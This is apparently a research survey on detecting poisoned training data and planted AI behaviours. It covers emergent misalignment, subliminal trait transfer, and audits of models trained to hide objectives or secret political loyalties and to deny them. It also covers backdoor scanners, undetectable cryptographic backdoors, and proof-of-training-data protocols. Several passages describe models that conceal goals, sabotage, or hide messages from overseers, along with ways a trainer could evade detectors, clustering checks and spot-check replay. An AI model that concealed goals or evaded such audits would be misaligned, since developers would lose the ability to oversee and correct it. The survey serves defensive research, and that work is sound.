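A reviewer can sometimes see a flaw in the data and still misjudge its effect. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which every answer contained a security flaw. None of the examples mentioned politics or the treatment of people. Yet the model sometimes said that AIs should enslave humans, praised Nazi ideology or suggested hiring a hitman. The researchers call this emergent misalignment. On a set of selected questions, 20 per cent of the model's answers were misaligned, compared with none from the original model. For the newer GPT-4.1, the figure was about 50 per cent.

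Training on the same insecure code did not make the model broadly misaligned when the user in each example explicitly asked for such code, perhaps for a lesson, so the flawed code alone does not account for the effect. Betley and colleagues suspect that the model learns from the intent the answers seem to reveal. A reviewer who checked only the code, and not the requests, could not tell the harmful dataset from the harmless one.

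Other narrow subjects have similar effects. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that training Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from zero to 40.7 per cent. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that the effect varies between evaluation questions. An auditor who asked only a few questions might miss it.

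Betley and colleagues also found misalignment after fine-tuning a base model that had no post-training, so the effect does not depend on safety training. In pretraining experiments by Tice and colleagues, however, documents about misbehaving AIs had no harmful effect on questions that the documents did not match, which suggests that the effects of bad examples may spread less widely in pretraining than in fine-tuning. An attacker would also need to control most of the fine-tuning data. Betley and colleagues cite a study in which misalignment appeared only when at least 75 per cent of the code examples were insecure. In the same study, a small amount of later training on good examples greatly reduced the misalignment.

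Models can generalise in odd ways even from true and innocent statements. In December 2025, Betley and a different group of colleagues reported that models trained on outdated bird names sometimes began to talk like people from the period when those names were in use. Other models, trained on individually harmless facts about Hitler, took on his persona. The paper also introduced inductive backdoors, in which a model works out the trigger and the behaviour by generalising instead of memorising examples that contain them.

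Draganov and colleagues built a backdoor of this kind. They filtered out references to both Reagan and Catholicism from the poisoned half of a dataset, yet the trained models favoured Catholicism more often when a question mentioned Reagan. A developer who searched the data for either term would not have found the examples responsible. On the Hitler data, by contrast, a filter built with knowledge of the attack flagged every example. The facts in that data are harmless only when read one at a time, so a reviewer who reads them together and knows what to look for has a good chance of noticing the attack.

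### Finding a trait without knowing what it is

A developer cannot know which trait to look for, and two methods from autumn 2026 try to work without that knowledge. SALVE, the method that Hu, Koyejo and Potts used to recover hidden traits, searches for the system prompt that makes a dataset least surprising to the model that wrote it. In principle the search has a correct answer. If the teacher wrote answers y to prompts x under a system prompt s*, the average surprise under any other prompt s is:

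surprise(s) = entropy of the teacher's answers + KL(s* ‖ s)

KL measures how far apart the two prompts' answer probabilities are. It is zero when s = s* and positive for any prompt that leads to different probabilities, so the true prompt gives the lowest total. There are too many possible prompts to check them all, so SALVE finds an approximate answer. On number lists from teacher models prompted to favor an animal, it produced a prompt naming the right animal in 18 of 20 runs, while seven common search methods never did.

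STIFLE, a method from Egan and colleagues, compares several datasets from the same teacher. The developer fine-tunes the same base model on each dataset separately and records how the weights change. A hidden trait should change the weights in much the same way every time, while skills such as coding or summarising should change them more for some datasets than for others. STIFLE therefore divides the average change in each direction by the variance of that change across datasets. Suppose a trait moves the weights by 1 on average with a variance of 0.1, and coding skill moves them by 3 on average with a variance of 6. The trait scores 10 and the skill scores 0.5, even though the skill moves the weights further.

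In tests on Qwen, the researchers used STIFLE to calculate the trait's direction from nine datasets and remove it from a model trained on a tenth. The animal preference disappeared and the model kept its performance on the task. Amplifying the direction instead made the model mention the animal in answers to unrelated questions, so a developer can see what the trait is. STIFLE returns a direction even when there is no trait, and the researchers tested it only on animal preferences in one model trained with LoRA. A backdoor might not produce such a consistent direction.

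Both methods work better with good records. STIFLE requires knowing which datasets came from the same teacher, and SALVE's main test relied on having the model that wrote the data. A developer who bought a mixture of unlabelled synthetic text would have trouble using either method.

### Provenance of synthetic data

In most of these experiments, the clearest evidence of tampering was in the teacher's system prompt. Anyone reading the prompt could see that the teacher loved Trump, which nobody could tell from a list of numbers. A provenance record for synthetic data should therefore include the full prompt as well as the exact version of the model. In these cases, a hash of the teacher's weights alone would not have revealed the tampering, because the weights had not been tampered with.

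A vendor could lie about the prompt, but the developer can catch this by regenerating part of the dataset from the declared inputs. The claimed origin is therefore useful evidence about whether the content is benign, which is rarely true for a web page. The record also has to cover discarded answers, because a vendor could run a harmless prompt many times and keep only the answers that suit its purpose. Every answer it kept would pass the regeneration check.

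Someone can shift a model's behavior by selecting training data without writing any. Hu, Koyejo and Potts selected existing comparisons from a public preference dataset by how well they agreed with a chosen trait. Training on these comparisons made models sycophantic or misaligned, including models from a different family than the one used for selection. Each comparison had a genuine source, and only a record of the selection step would have shown what happened. SALVE recovered descriptions of the traits in this experiment too.

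Records of training data should also cover the models that judge answers. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) trained students on a judge's scores, so the students never saw any of the judge's writing. The judge's trait passed to the student in 17 of 48 combinations of conditions, including some in which the students produced only numbers. Two of the 48 failed a validity check. A developer could record every training document and still leave out the judge, because the judge supplies no documents.

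If a teacher got its trait from fine-tuning, its system prompt could show no sign of the trait. Blank and colleagues confirmed that such teachers can also pass on traits. The developer then needs a record of the teacher's own training data and of any model that generated that data, much as Thompson's compiler made it necessary to ask which compiler had built the current one. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) followed chains of models in which each trained on the previous one's output. When a trait reached the first student, it faded only slowly in later ones, so a record that goes back one generation could miss the trait's source.

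For many datasets, nobody can complete such a record. Commercial developers rarely disclose what their models were trained on, so a company that buys a model's answers can record little more than the model's name and version. The company can still use the name to keep its sources varied, which would limit any one teacher model's share of the data. Chatbot text on the open web usually doesn't include even the name and version of the model that wrote it.

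## Blind tests of whether inspection finds planted data or a planted loyalty

If records of the training data are missing or untrustworthy, a developer can still inspect the data and the finished model. To measure how well this works, researchers plant a behaviour in a model and test whether auditors can find it without being told what it is.

### Audits for a hidden objective

In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, trained a model to seek high scores from reward models, even at users' expense, and to conceal that it was doing so. They then gave it to four teams of auditors. Three teams found the objective, as Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues report in *AuditBench* (2026). Those three could search the training data and examine the model's internals, while the fourth could only talk to the model. Lamerton and Roger report that asking the model directly never worked under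 realistic conditions, but that sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into parts that people can often interpret, could recover the objective.

With only four teams, the effect of access is hard to separate from the effect of skill. Anthropic therefore repeated the exercise with AI agents, which can attempt the same audit many times without remembering the answer. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that a single agent found the objective in 13 per cent of attempts. Agents tended to fixate on their first ideas, and pooling the findings of many agents raised the success rate to 42 per cent. Searching the training data by meaning and using interpretability tools were both key to success. The company developed the agents on the same puzzle it tested them on, so they might do worse on a new one.

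Sheshadri and colleagues built a larger test with 56 models, each trained to have one of 14 behaviours and not to confess to it. One behaviour is subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions. Another is hiding messages about AI welfare in the model's output when it believes it is writing training data. An AI investigator questioned each model and submitted ten guesses at its behaviour, succeeding if any was right.

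| Investigator's tools | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus pushing the model's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |
| Chat, plus starting the model's answers for it | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus having the model write the user's messages | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus having the model continue raw text | 58.0% |

In the last three rows, a second AI model wrote a wide variety of prompts for the investigator. When the investigator had to write its own, these techniques worked no better than chat alone.

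Success also depended on how the researchers had trained the model. Having the model continue raw text worked in 86.6 per cent of attempts on a group of models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it. The average across all tools was 22.2 per cent for the hardest group, which had learned from example conversations and received stronger training against confessing. An auditor of a real model would not know which group the model resembled.

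Interpretability tools helped less than they had in the earlier audit. They improved results on the easiest group and slightly worsened them on models with the stronger training against confessing. None of the tools searched the training data, so this benchmark does not show how much searching it would have helped.

In the earlier example, the chance of a planted tilt started at 10 per cent. A clean result from an audit that catches 58 per cent of tilts would lower it to about 4 per cent. The benchmark could not measure false alarms, because every model in it had a planted behaviour.

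In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a person working with an auditing agent identified all three models that the researchers had trained to sabotage Anthropic and flagged neither of two clean models. The sabotage models had no training in concealment, and two clean models are too few to estimate how often an audit raises a false alarm.

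### Narrow secret loyalties

Lamerton and Roger's secretly loyal models, which had 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters, were harder to detect. In test conversations where a user's extreme views would benefit the chosen politician, each model encouraged the user to act about 70 per cent of the time. The models almost never did so when the researchers substituted another politician.

The auditing tests varied how much the auditors knew, across five levels. At the first, auditors knew only that models can have hidden objectives. At the second, they also knew about secret loyalties. At the third, they knew what kind of user set off the behaviour. At the fourth, they instead knew which politician was involved, and at the fifth they knew both.

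The researchers tried five techniques at each level. They asked the model directly, wrote the beginning of its answer, wrote the beginning of a supposedly private scratchpad, had it continue text outside the chat format, and let it write the user's side of the conversation. They collected 30 responses per technique for each model and level.

At the first three levels, none of the techniques revealed the loyalty in any model. Knowing who the politician was helped a little. Direct questions then revealed it in 10 per cent of responses from the smallest and largest models and 17 per cent from the middle one. The scratchpad still revealed nothing, and no other technique exceeded 13 per cent.

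These samples are small. A technique that worked 10 per cent of the time would still have about a 4 per cent chance of failing 30 times in a row. The results show that these techniques are unreliable, but an auditor who asked thousands of varied questions might do better.

The researchers also used Petri, a program in which an AI auditor acts out scenarios with the model. Petri did not trigger the loyal behaviour at the first three levels. When Petri was given both the politician and the type of user, the trained models showed the behaviour in 40 to 50 per cent of conversations. But the original 1.5-billion-parameter model, which had no planted loyalty, gave loyal-looking answers in 70 per cent, so an auditor who saw only those answers could easily have accused a clean model.

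Comparing politicians gives a fairer test. When the loyalty was fully known, the five techniques got a positive result 18 per cent of the time for the politician the 7-billion-parameter model favoured, and 4 to 8 per cent for four others. *A framework for detecting secret loyalties in AI*, a hackathon entry from July 2026, describes something similar in another model, which denied any loyalty when asked but treated one company more leniently than another in otherwise identical scenarios. This is weak evidence because the entry covers a single model and gives no counts for the comparison.

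An auditor who didn't know the politician could try many names. Testing 100 politicians with 50 types of user, at 20 conversations each, would take 100,000 conversations. Lamerton and Roger consider such a search prohibitively expensive, although a large developer could probably afford one of this size. False alarms are a more serious problem. If each of the 5,000 combinations of politician and user type had a 1 per cent chance of a false alarm, about 50 innocent ones would look suspicious, and the search might still miss the real one.

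Some favouritism is much easier to see. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon, Lamerton and colleagues, 2026) mentions a deployed frontier model that consulted one individual's views before answering some politically sensitive questions.

### A monitor that reads the training data

Lamerton and Roger had more success inspecting the data. They mixed the planted conversations with ordinary ones in three proportions and drew 100 conversations at random from each mixture. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, rated each conversation from 1 to 5 for how concerning it was as training data. Its instructions did not mention politicians or loyalties.

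| Poisoned share of the data | Conversations rated 5 | Of those, poisoned |
|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 7 | 5 (71%) |
| 6.25% | 5 | 3 (60%) |
| 3.125% | 3 | 1 (33%) |

These percentages are based on only seven, five and three flagged conversations. With one correct flag out of three, the true figure could plausibly be from 6 to 79 per cent, so the table is poor evidence of how quickly the monitor's accuracy falls.

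It might fall because the number of correct flags shrank as the poison became rarer, while the number of false ones stayed the same. In every sample, the monitor gave the top rating to two harmless conversations, a false-alarm rate of about 2 per cent. Samples of this size would contain about 12, 6 and 3 poisoned conversations on average, so the monitor probably gave the top rating to fewer than half of them.

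Lamerton and Roger argue that even one flagged conversation is enough to start an investigation. That is reasonable for a small dataset, but at a 2 per cent false-alarm rate, a clean set of 100,000 conversations would produce about 2,000 flags.

The planted conversations were also conspicuous because some showed an assistant encouraging political violence. Planted data can look much more ordinary. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested three anomaly detectors and an AI judge on poisoned data that resembled normal, relevant training data, and most versions of these filters detected none of the poisoned examples. A monitor would have even less to notice in data like the number lists from models with a preference for a particular animal.

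### Finding 250 documents among 260 million

The monitor's false alarms become a much bigger problem in pretraining, where poison can be extremely rare. Suppose a corpus has 260 million documents and an attacker has planted 250, the number that was enough for a simple backdoor. A detector catches 90 per cent of poisoned documents and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of clean ones:

correct flags = 0.9 × 250 = 225

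false flags = 0.001 × 259,999,750 ≈ 260,000

Only about one in 1,157 flagged documents is poisoned, even though the detector classifies about 99.9 per cent of the corpus correctly. For half the flags to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to be below one in a million.

A false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent is optimistic. *TraceGuard* (2026) presents a poison filter for datasets of images and captions. The filter removed 5 to 10 per cent of the examples from clean single-source data and 20 per cent from a clean mixture of sources. At a 5 per cent false-alarm rate, a detector would flag 13 million documents in the example above.

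Reading 260,000 flagged documents at ten seconds each would take one reviewer about four months. Ten seconds may be enough to recognise gibberish, but judging whether an article about elections is part of a campaign takes longer. At five minutes each, the work would take almost 11 years. If reviewers caught 90 per cent of the poisoned documents and mistook 1 per cent of the clean ones for poisoned, the documents they judged to be poisoned would include about 200 that were and 2,600 that were clean.

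### What clustering, source records and crawl dates add

Documents from one campaign often have things in common, so a developer can look for patterns among the flagged documents. The first check groups documents by similar wording and keeps only those in a large group spread over many sites. The second uses source records to keep documents from sites less than a year old. The third keeps documents that first appeared in the same month as most of their group. The figures below are invented to show how the arithmetic works.

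| Check | Share of poisoned documents kept | Share of clean documents kept | Poisoned left | Clean left | Poisoned share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector's flags | – | – | 225 | 260,000 | 0.09% |
| Clustering | 80% | 2% | 180 | 5,200 | 3% |
| Source records | 80% | 5% | 144 | 260 | 36% |
| Crawl dates | 90% | 5% | 130 | 13 | 91% |

Reviewers could read the remaining 143 documents in a day or two. None of the three checks is impressive alone, but they work well together because the example assumes that a clean document that passes one is no more likely to pass the next. In practice, it often would be more likely. For instance, a new spam farm could pass all three because it publishes many similar pages on new sites in the same month.

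An attacker who knew about the checks could avoid them. Varied comments posted on established blogs over two years would look no more similar, recent or closely timed than ordinary text. The checks would then dismiss nearly all the poisoned documents as ordinary, along with the clean ones. Even a complete list of sources would reveal little about comments like those Graf and colleagues studied, because most of the list would be unrelated websites.

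Source records are more useful once a developer has a lead. If reviewers confirm that one article came from a propaganda site, they can look up the site's other pages, including ones the detector missed, much as Zhang and colleagues did with anti-AI sites.

### Tracing a behaviour back to its source

A suspicious behaviour can also be a lead. Training-data attribution tries to identify the documents responsible for something a model does. One approach uses influence functions, which estimate what would happen if the developer removed one document and retrained. Let z be the document, b an example of the behaviour and n the number of training documents. Then:

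change in loss on b ≈ (1/n) g_bᵀ H⁻¹ g_z

Here g_b and g_z are gradients, which describe how the loss on b and on z would change if each weight changed slightly. H describes how the training loss curves around the model's current weights. A positive result means the model would be less likely to produce b without z.

For a model with 7 billion parameters, H has about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries, so researchers have to approximate it. *Sovereign Context Protocol* (2026) lists several successors that need less computation and notes that such methods need access to the model's internals. A customer who can only chat with a model therefore can't use them.

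Planted documents also tend to be redundant. If an attacker plants 500 documents and 250 would have been enough, removing any one of them changes almost nothing. The investigator has to estimate the effect of removing the whole group without knowing which documents belong to it.

Another approach searches for documents that support what the model wrote. In *DataDignity*, Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026) tested this with 3,537 invented encyclopedia articles. They trained nine models on the articles and variants of them, then asked the models questions that the articles answered. Because the subjects were fictional, the models could not have learned the answers elsewhere. They also included decoys that kept an article's topic and much of its wording but removed or changed the relevant facts.

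The best standard search method put a correct source among its top ten results 37.3 per cent of the time. The researchers' own method, trained on answers with known sources, did so 52.2 per cent of the time. It still missed almost half the time in a collection of thousands of articles, and a pretraining corpus has billions of documents.

A document that supports an answer also may not be the one the model learned it from. *Tracing the Data Trail* (2026), a survey, explains that linking an output to every possible source would require a thorough tracing mechanism or a map from groups of the model's parameters to their training examples. If a model describes a country's elections as fair, for example, thousands of articles, some sincere and some paid for, may support the statement. A search could show that many of them came from the same ten websites, which would be worth investigating, but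 it could not show that those websites caused the answer.

Both approaches start with a behaviour that somebody has already noticed. In Lamerton and Roger's experiment, auditors who didn't have the politician's name never saw the loyal behaviour, so they would have had nothing to trace.

### Looking for backdoors in the weights

Some tools look for a backdoor before it shows up in a model's behaviour. IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, ran a programme called TrojAI that tested such tools on models their developers had not seen. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes two main methods. One looks for statistical oddities in the weights and works best on small models. The other, which was arguably more successful but takes much more computing power, works backwards from the model to find an input that triggers the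 backdoor.

Reese and colleagues describe large language models as an unsolved security challenge because there are too many possible inputs to search and a trigger can be an abstract idea. They also found that ordinary training can create weaknesses that work like backdoors, so finding one does not prove anyone planted it.

A newer scanner from Microsoft relies on models' tendency to memorise training data. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), it tries to extract memorised poison from the model, looks for recurring strings and tests which ones change the model's behaviour. In one test on backdoors that produced insecure code, it recovered a working trigger from most of six models. The scanner is less suited to triggers with no fixed wording. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) sampled 512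 pieces of text from a model whose backdoor responded to obsessive talk about Harry Potter, and only one was related to the backdoor. A value tilt has no trigger for such a scanner to find.

### Backdoors that nobody can detect

Better tools would not solve the problem in every case. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved that a dishonest trainer can plant backdoors that no efficient test will find. They give the example of a bank that hires a company to train a model for approving loans. The company trains an honest model h, then delivers a modified version h′:

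h′(x) = the company's choice, if the last part of x is a valid signature of the rest

h′(x) = h(x), otherwise

Here x is a loan application. The company can sell applicants a small change to the requested amount that encodes a signature and guarantees approval. The bank doesn't have the company's private key, so it cannot forge a signature and will never come across an application on which the two models differ.

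This construction works with any training procedure. Like most of modern cryptography, it assumes that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. The guarantee applies when the bank can only submit applications and see the results. Someone who examined the weights might notice the part that checks signatures.

The paper proves a second result for inspectors who have all the weights and the training data, but only for much simpler models. These models have one hidden layer, and their first set of weights is random and stays fixed during training. The dishonest trainer draws those weights from a distribution with a secret pattern. Telling them apart from ordinary random weights would require solving mathematical problems that cryptographers believe no efficient algorithm can solve. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*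 (2024) studies the same question for larger networks and language models.

Both theorems assume that the attacker is the trainer, so they do not show that poisoned web pages are undetectable. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that a backdoor planted through poisoned data would probably leave detectable traces. The theorems also do not cover a value tilt, which changes ordinary answers, so comparing the model with a clean version of itself would reveal it.

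The second theorem does expose a gap in attesting training data. In it, a dishonest trainer follows the agreed procedure on exactly the declared data, which can be entirely benign, and corrupts only the random numbers. To rule out this attack, a developer would also have to prove where those numbers came from. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the verifier could supply them or that several parties could generate them together.

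## Protocols for proving which data a model was trained on

A dishonest trainer can publish a clean list of training data and then train on something else. A verifier could check the list by repeating the training run. But according to *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023), a government that did this routinely would have to spend as much on computing as every AI developer combined. The paper introduced the term "proof of training data" and proposed a set of tests that need less computation.

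### Proof of learning and the attacks on it

These tests grew out of work on a different problem. *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) was meant to let a company prove that it had trained a model that somebody else claimed to own, and to let a company that outsources training check that its contractors had done the work.

In Jia and colleagues' scheme, the trainer saves copies of the weights during training, called checkpoints, and records which data it used between them. The verifier picks some pairs of neighbouring checkpoints, repeats the training steps between them and compares the result with the later checkpoint. A thief who has only the final weights lacks this history. Jia and colleagues argued that working backwards from those weights to a believable history would take at least as much computing as training the model.

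Later that year, *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2021) refuted this argument by showing that a forger can adjust a data point until training on it appears to produce whatever weights the forger wants. The forger can then create a valid-looking training history with much less computation than training requires. All seven researchers who proposed proof-of-learning, together with Congyu Fang, then described weaknesses in it in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022). *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) reports that fixing those weaknesses depends on a better understanding of how training works.

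Proving which data shaped a model is harder than proving that someone did the computation to train it. Proof of learning, a protocol for proving that the computation was done, only has to stop forgers who want to spend less than honest training would cost. A developer hiding a secret loyalty in a model might be willing to spend more.

In Choi and colleagues' definition of the problem, a trainer produces weights W* from a dataset D*, then gives the verifier a transcript. The transcript contains the dataset D that the trainer claims to have used, the code and settings, and a series of checkpoints ending in W*. A protocol works if the verifier almost always accepts an honest transcript and almost always rejects any false one that a trainer could feasibly produce.

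The protocol works only if the trainer cannot find a second dataset that would produce the same weights if training were done honestly. The verifier must also be able to tell when the checkpoints did not come from training on the declared data. Choi and colleagues assume that a trainer will lie only if it expects not to be caught, and that the verifier keeps the trainer's data and weights confidential.

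### A seed that depends on the data

Training begins from random weights and takes the documents in a random order, and both come from a number called the seed. A forger who can choose the starting weights can begin close to W*. One who knows the weights at some point in training can write documents that push them in a chosen direction. Choi and colleagues prevent both by calculating the seed from the dataset:

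s = H( H(d₁) + H(d₂) + … + H(dₐ) + r )

H is a hash function, d₁ to dₐ are the documents, and + means joining end to end. The trainer chooses r, a 32-bit number, so that it can run several experiments on the same data. A public formula then turns s into the starting weights and the document order.

Changing one letter in one document changes s and therefore the whole order. The trainer has to fix the documents before knowing what the weights will be when training reaches each one. If the checkpoints fit the declared order much better than a random one, a different dataset is very unlikely to have produced them.

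The formula also helps against the attack described by Goldwasser and colleagues in which a dishonest trainer corrupts only the random numbers. The trainer can no longer choose the distribution from which the starting weights are drawn, though it can still try about four billion values of r.

### The memorisation test

A model predicts a document unusually well just after training on it, and the advantage then fades. Choi and colleagues use this to check whether a checkpoint really came from the data listed before it. They measure how well a model with weights W has memorised document d:

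M(d, W) = average loss on held-out documents − loss on d

Loss measures how badly the model predicts a text, and the held-out documents are ones the trainer set aside and did not train on. The verifier then calculates how much M rose during the segment of training between two checkpoints:

jump = M(d, Wᵢ) − M(d, Wᵢ₋₁)

Suppose the average held-out loss falls from 3.00 to 2.99 over a segment, while the loss on one document in that segment falls from 3.05 to 2.94. M rises from −0.05 to 0.05, so the jump is 0.10.

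A single document is weak evidence, so the verifier samples many from the segment and counts how many have a larger jump than the median training document. If the checkpoint were unrelated to the segment, about half would. In a sample of 100, 70 or more would occur by chance only about once in 25,000 tries.

A similar comparison shows whether the trainer skipped some of the data it declared, which it might do to make room for undeclared data. Skipped documents should behave like held-out ones, so about 10 per cent of them should have jumps as low as the lowest tenth of held-out jumps. If only 5 per cent of a segment's documents have jumps that low, the trainer skipped at most about half the segment. In experiments on GPT-2, a small early language model, this test could distinguish honest segments from ones with only 5 per cent of the data missing.

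### Retraining selected segments

The memorisation test cannot find undeclared documents, because the verifier does not have them to test. Instead, the verifier looks for segments in which the weights moved unusually far, adds a few segments at random, and retrains them. If W′ is the verifier's result, the error is:

error = ‖W′ − Wᵢ‖ ÷ average of ‖W′ − Wᵢ₋₁‖ and ‖Wᵢ − Wᵢ₋₁‖

The double bars denote the distance between two sets of weights, so the error measures the gap between the two results relative to how far training moved the weights. The verifier investigates or rejects the transcript if the error exceeds a chosen tolerance.

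Choi and colleagues tested this on a 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, dividing its training into 18 segments. They secretly added data to one segment, either 50 per cent more text from the same source or 5 per cent more from GitHub. The memorisation test did not detect the additions, but the weights changed visibly more than in neighbouring segments, and retraining confirmed the mismatch. When they joined the start of one run to the end of another, the weights changed abruptly at the join and the later checkpoints showed no memorisation of the earlier data.

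The new tests take about 1.3 per cent of the original training compute. The verifier calculates losses on four samples, each equal to 1 per cent of the data, and calculating a loss takes about a third as much compute as a training step (4 × 1% × ⅓). This excludes retraining, and repeating just one of the 18 segments would add 5.6 per cent.

Choi and colleagues acknowledge that any check that takes so little compute is nearly certain to miss a dataset that differs in only a few documents, and that their method cannot yet detect inserted backdoors. In their own experiment, they added 5 per cent to a segment, or about 25 million tokens, which is nearly 60 times as much data as the 250 documents in Souly and colleagues' backdoor experiment. A trainer might also escape detection by editing the weights slightly, or by using a lower learning rate than it reported to make a suspicious change look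 smaller.

The method does not apply to reinforcement learning either, the stage when a corrupted reward model would change the assistant. The model writes much of its own training text during this stage, so nobody can hash that text in advance.

### Why honest runs produce different weights

The verifier needs a tolerance because two honest runs rarely end with identical weights. Computers round numbers after each operation, so the order of additions affects the result. For example, a machine that keeps three significant digits rounds 1,004 to 1,000, so adding 4 to 1,000 twice still gives 1,000. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010.

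Graphics processors split long sums across thousands of parallel units, and different types of processor split them differently, which changes how the results are rounded. *Project Greenhouse* (2026) warns that these differences will likely lead to different weights even with the same data, code and seed. A verifier who repeats the training to check the data must therefore tolerate small mismatches, and an attacker could hide poisoning that changes the weights by less than that tolerance.

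Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, removed the need for a tolerance. Their company, Gensyn, trained a model with 1.61 billion parameters using software that performs every operation in a fixed order, which makes it somewhat slower. The software also removes smaller differences between processors, such as how they treat numbers very close to zero. Any training step then gives exactly the same result on an ordinary processor, an NVIDIA graphics processor or an Apple one. The order of the documents also stays the same however many machines are used.

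Anyone can download a checkpoint, replay a training step on one machine and check that the result matches the published one bit for bit. Replaying the whole run would take one person far too long, so Donaghy and colleagues ask many volunteers to check different steps. If honest volunteers covered every step, they would detect even one undeclared document. This would require repeating the entire run on slower software than usual, and the developer would have to publish all the training data. So far the published audit covers only pretraining.

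### Training Witnesses

Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, keep replay affordable by doing it during training, on the trainer's own machines. A training step updates the weights and the optimizer state, a set of running averages that affect later steps. Their system makes a record of every step, in this order:

1. It records short fingerprints of the weights, the optimizer state and the batch of data before the update.
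2. The trainer performs the update, and the system records fingerprints of the new weights and optimizer state.
3. The system calculates a random-looking number from a hash of the record so far. In the main tests, this selects 1 per cent of steps for replay.
4. If it selects the step, the system repeats the update from the same starting point and compares the results.
5. It signs the record, adds a hash of the previous one and discards the signing key.

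The trainer must commit to a step's result before it learns whether the system will replay that step, so it cannot cheat only on steps that won't be checked. The hashes link the records into a chain, and the weights at the end of each step must match those at the start of the next. The system also seals the code for an update into a closed program and measures its size, so that the trainer can't hide training text in the code.

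Hashing all the weights at every step would be slow, so the system multiplies each weight matrix by a fixed random matrix with far fewer columns and hashes the much smaller result, which Liu and Sharma call a sketch. An edit must change many weights to leave the sketch unchanged. If the random matrix has 100 columns, the edit must change at least 101 weights in some row. Anyone with the finished model can calculate its sketch and check that it belongs to the chain.

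The records contain a fingerprint of every run of tokens of a set length, so outsiders can check whether a particular text was in the training data. They can check that a text was not used even if the developer publishes only the weights. Someone with copies of the Hanover Institute's reports could look for them in a model's training data this way. The fingerprints match only exact sequences of tokens, so they would miss a paraphrase.

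On a model with 2.02 billion parameters, the system increased training time by at most 19% and memory use by at most 11%. Liu and Sharma then added, removed and replaced training text. Their system detected the changes almost every time at poisoning rates that earlier research had found effective, while the method from Choi and colleagues did not reliably detect additions. However, Liu and Sharma spread the altered text evenly over the training steps, which makes it easier to detect than text concentrated in a few steps.

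### What Training Witnesses asks people to trust

A replay on the trainer's own machine is only as reliable as the program that supervises it, which Liu and Sharma call the attestor. The attestor holds the signing keys, and they ship it inside an obfuscated virtual machine, with its code scrambled to make it hard to understand or change. They assume that the trainer cannot imitate, copy or alter it. A trainer who broke it could sign a perfect record of a run that never happened.

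Assuming that the obfuscation will hold is a strong assumption about a developer with skilled engineers, full control of the hardware and months to take the program apart. The trainer's code and the supervising code also share a Python interpreter, and the paper calls the protection there "best-effort". Liu and Sharma's alternative is to run the attestor in a zero-knowledge virtual machine, which produces a cryptographic proof that a program ran correctly. That removes the need for obfuscation but would be slower, and the reported running times are for the obfuscated version.

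The assumption is easier to accept when a developer wants protection from its own staff. A security team could run the attestor on machines that the people preparing the data do not control, and nobody outside the company would need to see the data.

The mathematical guarantee also depends on how the trainer cheats. Training on altered data normally changes the optimizer state, which a replay compares in full, so each altered step has a 1 per cent chance of being caught. A trainer could instead edit the weights directly, choosing changes that leave the sketch and the optimizer state the same. A replay would then catch the edit only if the single weight that the system picks at random to compare was one of those changed.

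If the edit changed a thousandth of the weights, the proven chance of catching it would be 1% × 0.1%, or one in 100,000. In practice, such edits may be hard to make. When Liu and Sharma tried to change a 100-million-parameter model's behaviour without changing its sketch, the sketch detected every attempt shown in their plots.

### How many altered steps a spot check would catch

Suppose a trainer adds undeclared text to k training steps and the system independently replays each step with probability p. The chance that it replays at least one altered step is:

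1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

With p = 1 per cent and 250 altered steps, this is 1 − 0.99²⁵⁰, or about 92 per cent. With 10 altered steps it is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or 9.6 per cent.

| Altered steps | 1% replayed | 5% replayed | 10% replayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 40% | 65% |
| 50 | 39% | 92% | 99.5% |
| 250 | 92% | More than 99.9% | More than 99.9% |

A trainer who adds one poisoned document to each of 250 steps therefore takes a large risk. The trainer could reduce that risk by putting all the poisoned documents into one step. Souly and colleagues' 250 documents would fit into a single batch of the size Choi and colleagues used, and the system would then have a 1 per cent chance of replaying that step.

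However, Souly and colleagues found that tightly packed poison needs more examples to work, so the trainer may have to alter some minimum number of steps. Nobody has measured that minimum for a value tilt or a secret loyalty. If it were 50 steps, replaying 5 per cent of all steps would usually catch the trainer. If it were 10, catching the trainer 95 per cent of the time would require replaying about 26 per cent.

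Even a low chance of exposure might deter a company that would lose its customers if the public found out, but it might not deter an executive who hopes to gain great power from a model loyal to them. The protocol must also stop the trainer from restarting until a manipulated run escapes detection. A trainer that altered 250 steps would escape in about one in 12 runs, so Liu and Sharma require the trainer to register each attempt and the verifier to reject any run the trainer abandons.

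### Zero-knowledge proofs

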